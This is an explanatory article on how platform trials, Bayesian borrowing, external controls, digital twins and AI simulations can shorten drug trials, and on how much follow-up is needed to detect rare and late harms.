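The platform's newest trial to complete enrollment tests Neurizon Therapeutics' drug NUZ-001. In July, the company's *HEALEY ALS Platform Trial Regimen I enrolment completed* (2026) announced that 250 people had joined in under five months, which Neurizon called the platform's fastest enrollment. Treatment lasts 36 weeks. *Neurizon reaches new HEALEY ALS trial milestone* (Pinching, 2026) reports that the first participant completed treatment in November, four months after the last one had enrolled, so an interim look at 36-week results could not have reduced enrollment. Neurizon expects results in the second quarter of 2027. Even if all 250 people had joined on the first day, the company would have saved less than five months.

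A platform also needs a steady supply of drugs to make up for the time spent setting it up. Precision Promise, a pancreatic cancer platform that Berry describes, attracted only two drugs.

### What made the Covid-19 platforms fast?

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, is probably the most famous success of a platform design. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) give its timeline in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. The researchers began writing the protocol on March 9, 2020, and enrolled the first patient ten days later. They closed the dexamethasone group on June 8. On June 16, 99 days after they began the protocol, they announced that this cheap steroid cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed oxygen.

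The RECOVERY trial's dexamethasone group finished quickly without stopping early. It closed because it had reached its planned size of 2,000 patients, and the committee had no fixed stopping rules. The shared control group helped, although the first four treatments still competed for patients. Most of the speed came from rapid approval, simple paperwork and the epidemic itself, with more than 400 patients joining each day at the peak in April. Results also came quickly because the endpoint was death within 28 days and about a quarter of patients died.

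Recruitment could have been faster still, because hospitals enrolled only about 15 percent of eligible patients. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at 50 percent, RECOVERY would have filled its places by April 1 and reported on April 9. The reporting date seems too early, because it doesn't allow for the full 28 days of follow-up, which faster recruitment cannot shorten. Even the first patient, who joined on March 19, would not have reached day 28 until April 16, and someone who joined on April 1 would have reached it on April 29. Complete results would still have arrived almost seven weeks before the real announcement.

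REMAP-CAP, an international platform trial for severe pneumonia, grew out of the 2009 flu pandemic and had been enrolling patients since 2016. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that its researchers met about Covid-19 on January 23, 2020, finished adapting the trial by March 3 and enrolled the first Covid patient on March 9. RECOVERY was a new trial, yet it enrolled its first patient only ten days later. An existing platform is an advantage in a pandemic, but fast approval made up for most of REMAP-CAP's head start.

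The two trials also took different approaches to stopping. On November 19, 2020, REMAP-CAP announced that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that dampens inflammation, had a 99.75 percent probability of being better than no such treatment. The announcement was based on 303 patients and didn't give the size of the benefit. RECOVERY had already assigned 1,858 people in its own tocilizumab comparison, and its committee chose to continue.

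The NHS's *Interleukin-6 Receptor Antagonists in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19* summarises the fuller REMAP-CAP results, which supported the announcement. Another trial, COVACTA, had found no difference in deaths. RECOVERY, with 4,116 patients, later confirmed that tocilizumab saved lives and showed that it also helped people who were already taking dexamethasone. REMAP-CAP gave an answer sooner, but doctors needed the larger trial to know whether to combine the drugs.

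Waiting also kept RECOVERY from acting on a false alarm. In May 2020, a study of patient records linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to more deaths, and the British regulator asked the researchers to stop enrolling people in the trial's hydroxychloroquine group immediately. The committee reviewed the trial's own data, and the trial continued. Two weeks later, RECOVERY had enough evidence to rule out even a modest benefit, and the journal that had published the study retracted it.

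### What does borrowing earlier data save?

Bayesian statistics combines what researchers believed before a trial, called the *prior*, with the new results to produce a probability, such as REMAP-CAP's 99.75 percent. This method is convenient for a trial that changes often, but it doesn't shorten the trial by itself. In HEALEY, a drug has to reach a 97.9 percent probability of being better than placebo. According to *Design and Statistical Innovations in a Platform Trial for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, the designers chose this threshold to limit false positives to 2.5 percent, as a conventional trial would.

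Bayesian trials save time by putting earlier data into the prior. A trial that needs 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and enrolls 10 people a month, takes 20 months to enroll. If data from past trials are worth 50 control patients, the trial needs only 150 people and enrolls them in 15 months. For a rare disease with two new participants a month, using the same data would save more than two years. The follow-up after the last person joins takes just as long.

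Occasionally, borrowing data from earlier trials replaces a new trial. In 2003 the FDA approved Pravigard Pac, a package of aspirin and the statin pravastatin, based on a Bayesian analysis of five existing trials. Those trials had randomised patients to pravastatin but not to aspirin, so differences between the patients who took aspirin and those who didn't could have biased the aspirin comparison.

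Borrowed controls can bias a trial's results if they differ from its current patients. If care has improved, past controls will have done worse than today's, so a useless drug may look helpful. HEALEY's model therefore borrows more from other placebo groups when their results are similar and less when they differ. I-SPY 2 adjusted its older controls for changes over time and gave them less weight. Both trials also kept enrolling their own controls, which makes a mismatch easier to detect than in a trial that relies entirely on outside patients.

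In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for a trial's main analysis. It asks companies to choose and justify the prior in advance and to explain how much it affects the result, according to the agency's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). They also have to define success before the trial and generally use simulations to show how often the design would reach a wrong conclusion. The FDA expects the methods to be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where borrowing data from outside the trial saves the most time.

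Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the FDA's draft guidance mainly as a list of what companies must justify, rather than as permission to use Bayesian methods. Preparing those justifications adds administrative time at the start, because the FDA wants the details early enough to discuss them before the first patient enrolls, and companies have to run any simulations before that discussion. For a common disease, where borrowing data might save only a few months of recruitment, the extra preparation could offset much of that saving. Trials designed since January have had little time to finish, so no one has yet measured how much time the guidance saves.

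## Can past or simulated patients replace a control group?

Past patients can replace a control group when an untreated disease follows a predictable course and the drug makes a large difference. Simulated patients can make a randomised trial smaller, but they can't yet show that a drug works. Both methods save accumulation time, but the people who take the new drug still need the full follow-up.

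An *external control*, also called a synthetic control arm, is a comparison group taken from patients outside the trial. Bayesian borrowing usually adds such patients to a trial's own controls. With a fully external control, everyone in the trial can receive the drug.

### How does an external control work?

The gene therapy company uniQure is using an external control to seek approval for AMT-130, a treatment for Huntington's disease. This inherited disease gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain, and no approved drug slows it. Surgeons infuse AMT-130 into the brain once. In its application, uniQure (2026) compared three years of results from treated patients with records from Enroll-HD, a registry that follows people with the disease.

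Researchers first choose the records. They apply the trial's entry rules to the registry and keep only people who could have joined.

They then match or weight those people to resemble the trial's patients. uniQure matched them by *propensity score*, the estimated probability that someone with a given set of traits would be in the trial rather than the registry. Comparing people with similar scores balances the traits used to calculate the score. Weighting balances traits by counting some records more than others. If half of the trial's patients are under 40 but only a fifth of the registry's are, each younger person in the registry counts as 2.5 people and each older one as 0.625.

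Next, researchers align the start of follow-up. For a treated patient, follow-up starts around the day of surgery. A person in the registry had no surgery, so researchers have to pick a visit at which that person met the entry rules and count from there.

The FDA wants companies to settle all of this before the trial begins, including which outside patients they will use, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms*. Otherwise a company could try several registries and report the most favorable comparison.

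An external control can save a lot of time. Suppose a randomised trial takes 16 months to enroll 1,000 people and follows each for 18 months, so it lasts 34 months. Chance affects the average result in both groups of 500. It hardly affects the average in a very large set of patient records, so a trial that used those records as its control would need only 250 treated patients for the same precision. Enrollment would take 4 months and the trial would last 22. The controls' follow-up has already happened, but each treated patient must still be followed for 18 months after joining.

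### How can the comparison mislead?

More records reduce chance error but not bias. The most common bias is *confounding*, in which the groups differ in something besides treatment that affects the outcome. Matching can correct only for recorded traits.

In the late 1980s and 1990s, many doctors treated breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow or blood stem cells. Women with advanced cancer seemed to live much longer after this treatment than past patients had on ordinary chemotherapy. But doctors offered it only to women healthy enough to survive it. Researchers in Houston later studied 1,581 women who had received ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant lived a median of 30 months, compared with 17 for the others. Choosing healthier patients could therefore make a useless treatment appear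 to add about a year of life.

When American researchers finally randomised women with advanced disease, median survival was 24 months with the transplant and 26 months without it. Tens of thousands of women had already received the treatment. The randomised trials had recruited slowly, partly because women could get a transplant outside them, so the misleading comparison probably delayed the answer.

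*Immortal time* is a period in which patients in one group can't die or have another outcome, because of how researchers defined the group. *FDA Guidance Explained* (2026) gives the example of measuring survival from the time an earlier treatment fails. Patients who die before they can start the new drug never enter the treated group, but similar patients remain among the controls. Suppose 10 percent of patients die each month and the trial's patients start a useless drug three months after their earlier treatment failed. Median survival would be 6.6 months for the controls and 9.6 for the treated patients, so the drug would appear to add three months of life.

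Outcomes may also be *measured differently* in the two groups. Trial staff scan tumours on a fixed schedule, while doctors treating the controls may wait for symptoms and so detect the same growth later, which would make the drug look worse than it is. Ratings that depend on judgement tend to favour the drug, because patients and staff know who received it.

### A case where the difference was large enough

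In April 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa for CLN2 disease, a rare inherited brain disease in which children usually lose the ability to walk and talk by about age six. About two dozen children joined the main trial, and all received the drug. Researchers compared them with 42 untreated children from earlier records. On a six-point scale of walking and language, the untreated children lost an average of 2.12 points every 48 weeks, and the treated children lost 0.27.

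Differences in care or scoring could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it, because untreated children decline so fast and reliably. The FDA approved the treatment only for slowing the loss of walking.

### How much depends on the choice of records?

The evidence for AMT-130 is harder to judge because the result's statistical significance depends on the comparison group. In September, uniQure (2026) announced four-year results for 12 patients on the high dose. On a combined score for movement, thinking and daily functioning, they declined 44 percent more slowly than an updated set of controls, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.144). Compared with the company's earlier set of controls, they declined 54 percent more slowly (p = 0.041), which meets the usual 0.05 threshold.

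uniQure blames missing data and survivor bias in the updated controls. People who decline quickly are more likely to drop out of a registry, so those who remain after four years tend to be healthier, which would make the treatment look weaker. This may be correct, but the company ran the second analysis after the fact. On a separate scale of daily functioning, the slowing was 61 percent with the updated controls and 68 percent with the earlier ones, so the evidence doesn't rest entirely on one comparison. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* calls the results hopeful but complex.

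The American part of the trial began with a randomised control group of ten people who had sham surgery. Four of them switched to the real treatment after about a year, too soon for a good comparison in a disease that progresses so slowly.

The FDA has also changed its mind about this evidence. In November 2025, uniQure said that the agency no longer considered the external comparison adequate as the main evidence for approval. Boggs reports in *Flexibility restored* that by June 2026 the FDA was willing to accept an application based on the three-year data. Bell (2026) notes in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* that the reversal followed the departures of Makary and of Vinay Prasad, who had overseen gene therapies.

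The FDA is due to decide by May 1, 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026). uniQure is seeking accelerated approval, and its confirmatory trial will randomise about 200 people and measure daily functioning after 36 months. Even if everyone joined in January 2027, the results would not be complete until 2030. Using an external control could therefore give patients access to the therapy more than two years before the randomised results.

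### What do regulators accept?

The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from June, warns that externally controlled trials often have a high potential for bias. It says they can still support effectiveness under six conditions:

- Researchers know well how the disease progresses without treatment.
- The outside patients closely resemble the treated ones.
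- Both groups receive very similar other care.
- The endpoint is objective, meaningful and measured in a comparable way.
- Follow-up starts at a comparable point.
- The effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

Cerliponase alfa comes close to meeting the last condition on its own. AMT-130 has the advantage of targeting a well-studied disease, but its endpoints depend partly on interviews and judgement, and its estimated effect depends on which controls are used.

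The FDA's more detailed advice, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), was still a draft in June 2026. In February the FDA proposed a framework for treatments tailored to specific genetic defects. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes it as an alternative to randomised trials for very rare diseases, in which companies could compare treated patients with the known course of the disease. Some patients and companies want the FDA to be more flexible. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reports that a few commenters on another FDA proposal asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials.

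The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that the EU has no specific guidance on external controls and no standard definition of them. The agency planned to discuss a draft of the reflection paper in the last quarter of 2026 and adopt a final version by the second quarter of 2027. It expects the paper to cover *target trial emulation*, in which researchers first write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copy its entry rules, starting point and analysis as closely as the records allow. This helps to prevent immortal time, but it can't adjust for a trait that nobody recorded.

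### What does a digital twin save?

A *prognostic digital twin* is a prediction of how a trial participant would do without the treatment. Researchers train a model on past patients and then give it each new participant's age, symptoms and test results from before the trial. It might predict a loss of two points over 18 months for one person with Alzheimer's disease and half a point for someone else with the disease. Researchers still randomise participants to the drug or a placebo.

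Twins help because much of the variation in a trial has nothing to do with the drug. One group may happen to include more people who were going to decline quickly. Researchers can remove the predictable part of this variation by adjusting for each person's prediction:

variance after adjustment = (1 − R²) × variance before adjustment

R is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the variance, so with a correlation of 0.5, and therefore an R² of 0.25, it needs a quarter fewer patients. In the trial with 16 months of enrollment and 18 of follow-up, this shortens enrollment by 4 months, which cuts the total from 34 months to 30.

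| Correlation | Patients needed | Enrollment | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No twins | 1,000 | 16 months | 34 months |
| 0.5 | 750 | 12 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 510 | 8 months | 26 months |
| 0.9 | 190 | 3 months | 21 months |

However good the predictions become, the trial can't take less than 18 months unless researchers shorten the follow-up. If they kept all 1,000 people and the gap between the groups grew steadily, a correlation of 0.5 would let them stop after about 15.6 months. That would save less time than enrolling fewer people, and it would tell them less about lasting effects.

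The saving is also smaller in practice because most trials already adjust for simple traits such as age and the starting score. If those traits give an R² of 0.15 and adding a twin raises it to 0.25, the twin reduces the number of patients needed by only another 12 percent, which saves about two months of enrollment.

Companies may prefer to use the gain to shrink the placebo group. At a correlation of 0.5, a trial with 500 people on the drug could have 300 on placebo instead of 500. That takes 800 people rather than 750, so it saves slightly less time, but volunteers may be more willing to join if they are less likely to get a placebo.

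A poor model does little harm when researchers use it this way. They still compare two randomised groups, so a useless prediction leaves the trial about as precise as it would have been without the twins. If the twins replaced the placebo group entirely, an error in the model would directly bias the estimate of the drug's effect, as an error in an external control does.

Regulators are therefore more comfortable with the adjustment. In 2022 the EMA endorsed one version, PROCOVA, for phase 2 and 3 trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale. FDA guidance from 2023 lets companies adjust for traits measured before treatment if they specify the method in advance.

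### Can a simulation replace the whole trial?

Some companies now simulate both the patients and the drug. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report, describes simulations that take a month or less. In July, the Copenhagen startup BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials, and by October five of six had been correct. It correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine, failure for a muscular dystrophy drug and a heart drug, and a weak benefit for another heart drug. It wrongly predicted success for Novartis' pelacarsen. That drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, but didn't prevent heart attacks or strokes.

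These predictions were made before the results came out, which makes them much better evidence than explanations of old trials. But there were only six, and someone flipping a coin would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. The record is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36 to nearly 100 percent.

Even an accurate simulator would be more useful for choosing trials than for replacing them. Beasley reports that regulators approve about 12 percent of drug candidates. Suppose that 12 of 100 candidates work, and that a simulator correctly judges five in six of those that work and five in six of those that don't. It would pass 10 of the working drugs and about 15 of the others. A company that tested only those 25 would succeed 40 percent of the time instead of 12, and would avoid about 73 pointless programmes. But if regulators approved all 25 without a trial,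 about 15 would be useless. A conventional trial wrongly finds a benefit for about one useless drug in forty, compared with one in six for the simulator.

A simulation is also limited by what its makers know about the body. BioinvestGPT's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, says the company got pelacarsen's mechanism wrong because it hadn't accounted for inherited differences in the size of the particle. A randomised trial can show that a drug doesn't work, or that it causes strokes, before anyone understands why.

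Predictions based on past trials may be too pessimistic in fields where most drugs have failed. BioinvestGPT predicts that two phase 3 lupus trials of Biogen's litifilimab, whose results are due by the end of 2026, will fail. Biogen's Diana Gallagher objects that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm trained on that history could be prone to predicting failure. Such an algorithm could be right about most drugs and still wrongly predict failure for the rare one that works.

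Deciding what to test is difficult for AI. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) gave AI agents fictional drug programmes with limited time and money. The best agent achieved 48 percent of the value available to a developer who knew the truth about every drug, while a developer following fixed rules achieved 58 percent. The agents were much better at analysing individual trials.

Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, says human trials will always be necessary. But he expects that by 2027 to 2029 people will probably consider it unethical to put patients in a trial that is likely to fail. In the example of 100 candidates, a rule against such trials would spare patients about 73 useless drugs but also block two that work.

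## How long must patients be followed to know that a treatment is safe?

For a typical drug intended for long-term use, regulators expect about 1,500 people to take it before approval, including at least 100 who take it for a year. That is enough to find common side effects that appear early. Researchers need more patients to find rare harms and longer follow-up to find late ones. They often discover both kinds only after approval.

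### How many patients does it take to find a rare harm?

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Under the *rule of three*, researchers who see no cases among n patients can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would very probably have produced at least one case. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 5 percent chance of missing the harm, and a trial of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance.

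The rule is most useful for harms that almost never happen without the drug, such as sudden liver failure in a young adult, because a single case is enough to make doctors suspicious. For a common problem, researchers have to compare rates. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people would have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug adds one more. A one-year trial would need about 220,000 people in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting the increase. Researchers detected odanacatib's extra strokes partly because the trial was so large.

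Doctors can still detect a rare harm quickly if enough people receive the treatment. About 22,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine in its main trial, too few to rule out harms rarer than about 1 in 7,000. The FDA authorised the vaccine in February 2021. Six weeks later, doctors had reported six cases of an unusual clot in the brain among nearly seven million vaccinated Americans, and health officials paused its use. The clots appeared within two weeks of the injection, so following the trial's participants for longer than two months would not have helped.

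Wider use also brings in different kinds of patients. The main trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, enrolled boys aged four to seven who could walk. After approval, two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure. AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) reports that the FDA then restricted the treatment to patients who can walk and added a *boxed warning*, the most prominent warning on an American drug label.

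### Why don't more patients reveal a late harm?

Suppose a drug causes no cancer for four years and then gives 1 percent of patients cancer in year five. Researchers who follow patients for only one year will see no cases caused by the drug, whether they follow 3,000 patients or three million. If they follow 300 patients for five years, they have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If a tenth of the remaining patients drop out each year, they would have to start with about 500 to have the same chance.

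Researchers can obscure this difference by counting *patient-years*, the number of patients multiplied by the average time they spend in the study. Following 3,000 people for one year or 600 people for five years gives 3,000 patient-years. The two studies are equally informative only if the risk is the same every year. With the drug in the example, the larger group would have no cases and the smaller group would have about six.

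No formula gives the right length of follow-up. Even if no patient is harmed in the first five years, researchers can't infer how likely harm is in year six unless they know something about how the drug could cause it.

### Harms that took months, years or decades to appear

| Treatment | Late harm | Delay | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fialuridine, for hepatitis B | Liver failure | About 3 months | 7 of 15 |
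| CAR-T cells, for blood cancers | New cancers of the immune system's T cells | 1 to 19 months | 22 after more than 27,000 treatments |
| Natalizumab, for multiple sclerosis | Brain infection | Mostly more than a year | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Early gene therapy, for severe immune deficiency | Leukaemia | 2 to 6 years | 5 of 20 |
| Skysona, for a brain disease of boys | Blood cancers | 14 months to 10 years | 10 of 67 |
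| DES, given in pregnancy | Cancer in daughters | Typically 15 to 25 years | About 1 in 1,000 daughters |

Fialuridine's lag was short, but the earlier trials had been even shorter, treating patients for at most four weeks. In June 1993, 13 weeks into a planned six-month study, one patient went to hospital with liver failure, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Researchers told everyone else to stop taking the drug, yet six more patients became severely ill over the next few weeks, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995). Five patients died, and two others probably survived only because they received liver transplants. Stopping a trial at the first sign of trouble is less effective when harm is delayed, because other patients may already have been harmed.

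When that trial began, researchers knew that eight patients from earlier trials of fialuridine and a related drug had died, at least one of them of liver failure. Patients in those trials were often already seriously ill, and hepatitis B can itself destroy the liver, so it was hard to tell whether the drugs had contributed to the deaths.

DES, a synthetic oestrogen, had the longest lag. Doctors gave it to millions of pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer that almost never occurs at that age, and compared each with four other women born at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 comparison mothers had. Forty families were enough because the cancer was so rare, but nobody could have done the study much earlier, since the daughters had to grow up first.

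But doctors could have avoided much of the damage from DES without waiting to see how the daughters fared. By 1953 a placebo-controlled trial in Chicago had found that DES didn't prevent miscarriages, yet doctors kept prescribing it for another eighteen years.

The cause of the gene therapy leukaemias is well understood. To make a lasting change, researchers use a modified virus to insert a gene into the patient's DNA. If the inserted gene lands next to a gene that controls growth, the cell can start to multiply, and it may take years to become a cancer. After the first leukaemias, many developers switched to lentiviruses, which they expected to be safer.

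Skysona uses a lentivirus to treat cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain's white matter in young boys. FDA (2025) reports that 3 of the 67 trial participants had developed a blood cancer by the time of approval in 2022, and 10 had by July 2025. Three more years of following the same patients showed that the risk was more than three times as high as it had seemed.

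CAR-T cells are a patient's own immune cells, genetically altered to attack a cancer. By the end of 2023, the FDA had counted 22 cases of a new cancer in treated patients, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 1,200. This is probably an underestimate, because many of the patients had been treated only recently and others had died of their original cancer before a new one could develop.

### How often do safety problems emerge after approval?

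In the best-known count of safety problems found after approval, published in *JAMA* in 2017 and summarised by Fricker for ecancer, Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They looked for withdrawals on safety grounds, new boxed warnings and public safety communications, and found 123 such events, including three withdrawals. Within ten years of approval, 30.8 percent of the drugs had at least one event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years.

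Those 4.2 years measure the time until the FDA acted, not the time the harm took to develop. They include the time needed for enough patients to take the drug, for doctors to report cases, and for the agency to investigate. MDedge notes that most of the main trials behind approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so many of the harms may have been rare rather than late.

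*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 percent), at a median of 2.2 years. This share is much higher than the one Downing and colleagues found, but it includes drugs with additions to the ordinary warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. Six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons, so at most 12 drugs (23 percent) would count under something close to the older definition.

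Some problems take much longer to emerge. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study in which half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. A drug's estimated chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market was 20 percent over 25 years.

Faster approval has a mixed relationship with safety. Pharmacy Times reports that in Downing's study, safety events were more common for drugs with accelerated approval and for those the FDA approved just before its deadline, but less common for drugs reviewed in under 200 days. Those reviews may have been short because the FDA had few questions about the applications.

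### What do regulators require?

American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on the basic numbers in 1994 through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) gives them for drugs that people take for more than six months to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. The last column applies the rule of three.

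| Patients | Time on the drug | Highest likely rate if none has the harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short-term use | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 1 year | 3 in 100 |

The guideline states that trials aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It relies on the observation that most side effects first appear within a few months, though it notes that information on their timing is incomplete. Companies need more data if animal studies or similar drugs point to a late harm.

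Researchers may also need more safety data if they have measured the benefit only with a surrogate endpoint. This could reduce the savings from surrogates. A bone density trial of 500 to 1,000 women might be large enough to show that an osteoporosis drug works but too small to provide the safety data.

These rules add little to the time before approval. The only long requirement is that 100 patients take the drug for a year, which most companies can fit into a phase 3 trial they would run anyway. They can usually apply with six months of data and send the rest during the review or, in Europe, after approval.

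For gene therapies, the long follow-up comes after approval. The FDA's 2020 guidance recommends 15 years of follow-up for treatments that insert genes into a patient's DNA, up to 15 for gene editing, and up to five for treatments that use adeno-associated virus, which rarely inserts itself. The guidance recommends a physical examination every year for the first five years. After that, a yearly phone call or questionnaire can be enough.

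The FDA required a 15-year study of Skysona when it approved the treatment in September 2022, so the study can't finish before 2037. Such a study is hard to keep going because patients move and companies fail. Skysona's maker, bluebird bio, changed owners in 2025. *Who Should Track Gene Therapy Outcomes Long Term?* (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026) describes a November panel at which specialists were still debating who should be responsible for the follow-up.

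Approval therefore usually moves safety follow-up to after launch rather than eliminating it, much as accelerated approval does with confirmatory trials. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a wider shift at the FDA over the past decade towards faster approvals, often based on fewer and shorter trials, and more reliance on evidence gathered after approval.

Detecting harm also depends on whether anyone looks for it. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. They suggest that active monitoring reveals more harm, though the FDA may have asked for those analyses because it already suspected a problem.

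### Which animal studies can companies skip?

Companies often give drugs meant for long-term use to rats for two years, most of a rat's life, to see whether the drugs might cause cancer. In 2012 regulators began to examine whether they could predict the result of this test from a drug's mechanism, its effects on hormones and genes, and shorter animal studies.

In the *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024), companies submitted predictions for drugs before the rat results were available, and regulators in up to five regions judged each drug independently. In 12 of the 45 completed cases (27 percent), the company and all the regulators agreed that the rat study would add nothing useful.

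Of the 12 drugs that at least some regulators had judged unlikely to cause cancer in either rats or humans, one caused uterine cancer in rats at doses not far above the human dose. The six-month study had already shown that the rats' wombs were much heavier than normal. Nobody recognised this as a warning sign at the time, but it is now treated as one.

The ICH changed its guideline on carcinogenicity testing in August 2022, ten years after starting the revision. FDA's *S1B(R1) addendum to S1B testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* lets companies argue from existing evidence that a two-year rat study isn't worth running. The change spares animals and saves money, but it often won't speed up approval, because companies can run the rat study at the same time as the human trials.

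The FDA has also proposed cutting long animal studies of antibodies that bind to a single target. FDA's *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), a draft from December, advises that studies of more than three months in monkeys, dogs or pigs are generally unnecessary if the company also assesses the risk from other evidence. These antibodies mostly cause harm by doing too much of what they are designed to do, so researchers can infer a lot about the risk from the target. If an antibody doesn't bind to its target in any animal, the draft recommends no animal toxicity studies.

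This would shorten a standard six-month study by three months, but it would shorten the whole programme by that much only if people were waiting for the result. The FDA's announcement says a typical antibody programme uses more than 100 monkeys, at about $50,000 each. It also says the reform may bring drugs to market sooner, but doesn't estimate by how much. Cancer drugs follow separate rules, and the FDA's draft *Oncology Pharmaceuticals* (May 2026) offers similar advice for some of them.

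Natalizumab gives some support to the FDA's position. The antibody keeps immune cells out of the brain. JC virus, which causes the brain infections, naturally infects only humans, so a longer monkey study would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem.

In September, the FDA (2026) replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations to clarify that companies can use cell-based tests and computer models where appropriate. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence, so any time saved will depend on how good the alternatives are.

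### Can prediction, records or a staged release shorten the wait?

Predicting harm from a drug's mechanism is the only one of these approaches that could remove lag time. Fialuridine probably damaged the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and CDEK notes that animal studies hadn't predicted this. In 2014 researchers gave the drug to mice with livers made largely of human cells, and the mice developed liver failure within two weeks. This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which drug to test and what to look for.

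Chips lined with human liver cells are meant to find such drugs in advance. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that in a study of 27 drugs, one chip detected 87 percent of the toxic ones and raised no false alarms about the others. At that rate it would miss about one toxic drug in eight. The study was also too small to rule out false alarms for one harmless drug in ten, and would have been even if all 27 drugs had been harmless. The FDA hasn't yet qualified the chip, and a test that lasts days or weeks can't detect a cancer that takes years to grow.

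For gene therapies, doctors can look for an early stage of the harm. Each inserted gene marks its cell and all of that cell's descendants, so a blood test can show whether one family of cells is taking over. The FDA recommends this test at least twice in the first year after treatment with Skysona and annually afterwards. Like a surrogate endpoint, the test can mislead, because some of these expanding families never become cancers.

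Searching medical records reduces accumulation time and administrative time. The heart attack example needed 220,000 people in each group. Most trials can't include that many, but the FDA's Sentinel system can, because it searches insurance and hospital records covering tens of millions of people. However, these patients aren't randomised, so the kind of confounding that made bone marrow transplants look effective could also make a safe drug look dangerous if doctors tend to give it to sicker people.

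Records can't show what happens in a new drug's fifth year of use until that year has passed. They are much more useful when a company wants to use an old drug for a new disease, because patients may already have taken it for decades.

In a *staged release*, a company first offers a drug to a limited group under close monitoring and widens access as data accumulate. This doesn't shorten the lag, but it exposes fewer people in the meantime. Suppose 10,000 new patients a year could start the drug that gives 1 percent of patients cancer in year five. With unrestricted sales, 50,000 people would have started it by the end of year five, and about 500 of them would eventually develop cancer. If the company had treated only 300 people and waited, about three would.

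The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 based on one year of data from two-year trials. The makers suspended sales three months later, after the first brain infections. Doctors re-examined about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials and found three cases. Sales resumed in 2006, and every US patient had to join a monitoring programme.

By 2012 there had been 212 infections among about 100,000 patients worldwide, enough to show who was most at risk. Among people with no sign of past infection with the virus, the rate was below 1 in 10,000. It was about 1 in 90 among those who had been infected, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors can now test for the virus before prescribing the drug. A trial of 3,000 people could not have shown these differences in risk.

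### When does waiting cost more lives than it saves?

Patients who could benefit from a drug may die while researchers wait for late harms to appear. If the drug in the staged-release example also saves the lives of 2 percent of the people who take it, withholding it from 49,700 people for five years would result in about 1,000 deaths and prevent about 500 cancers, not all of them fatal. Researchers also don't know in advance whether the late harm exists. If its probability were only one in ten, the wait would prevent about 50 cancers on average.

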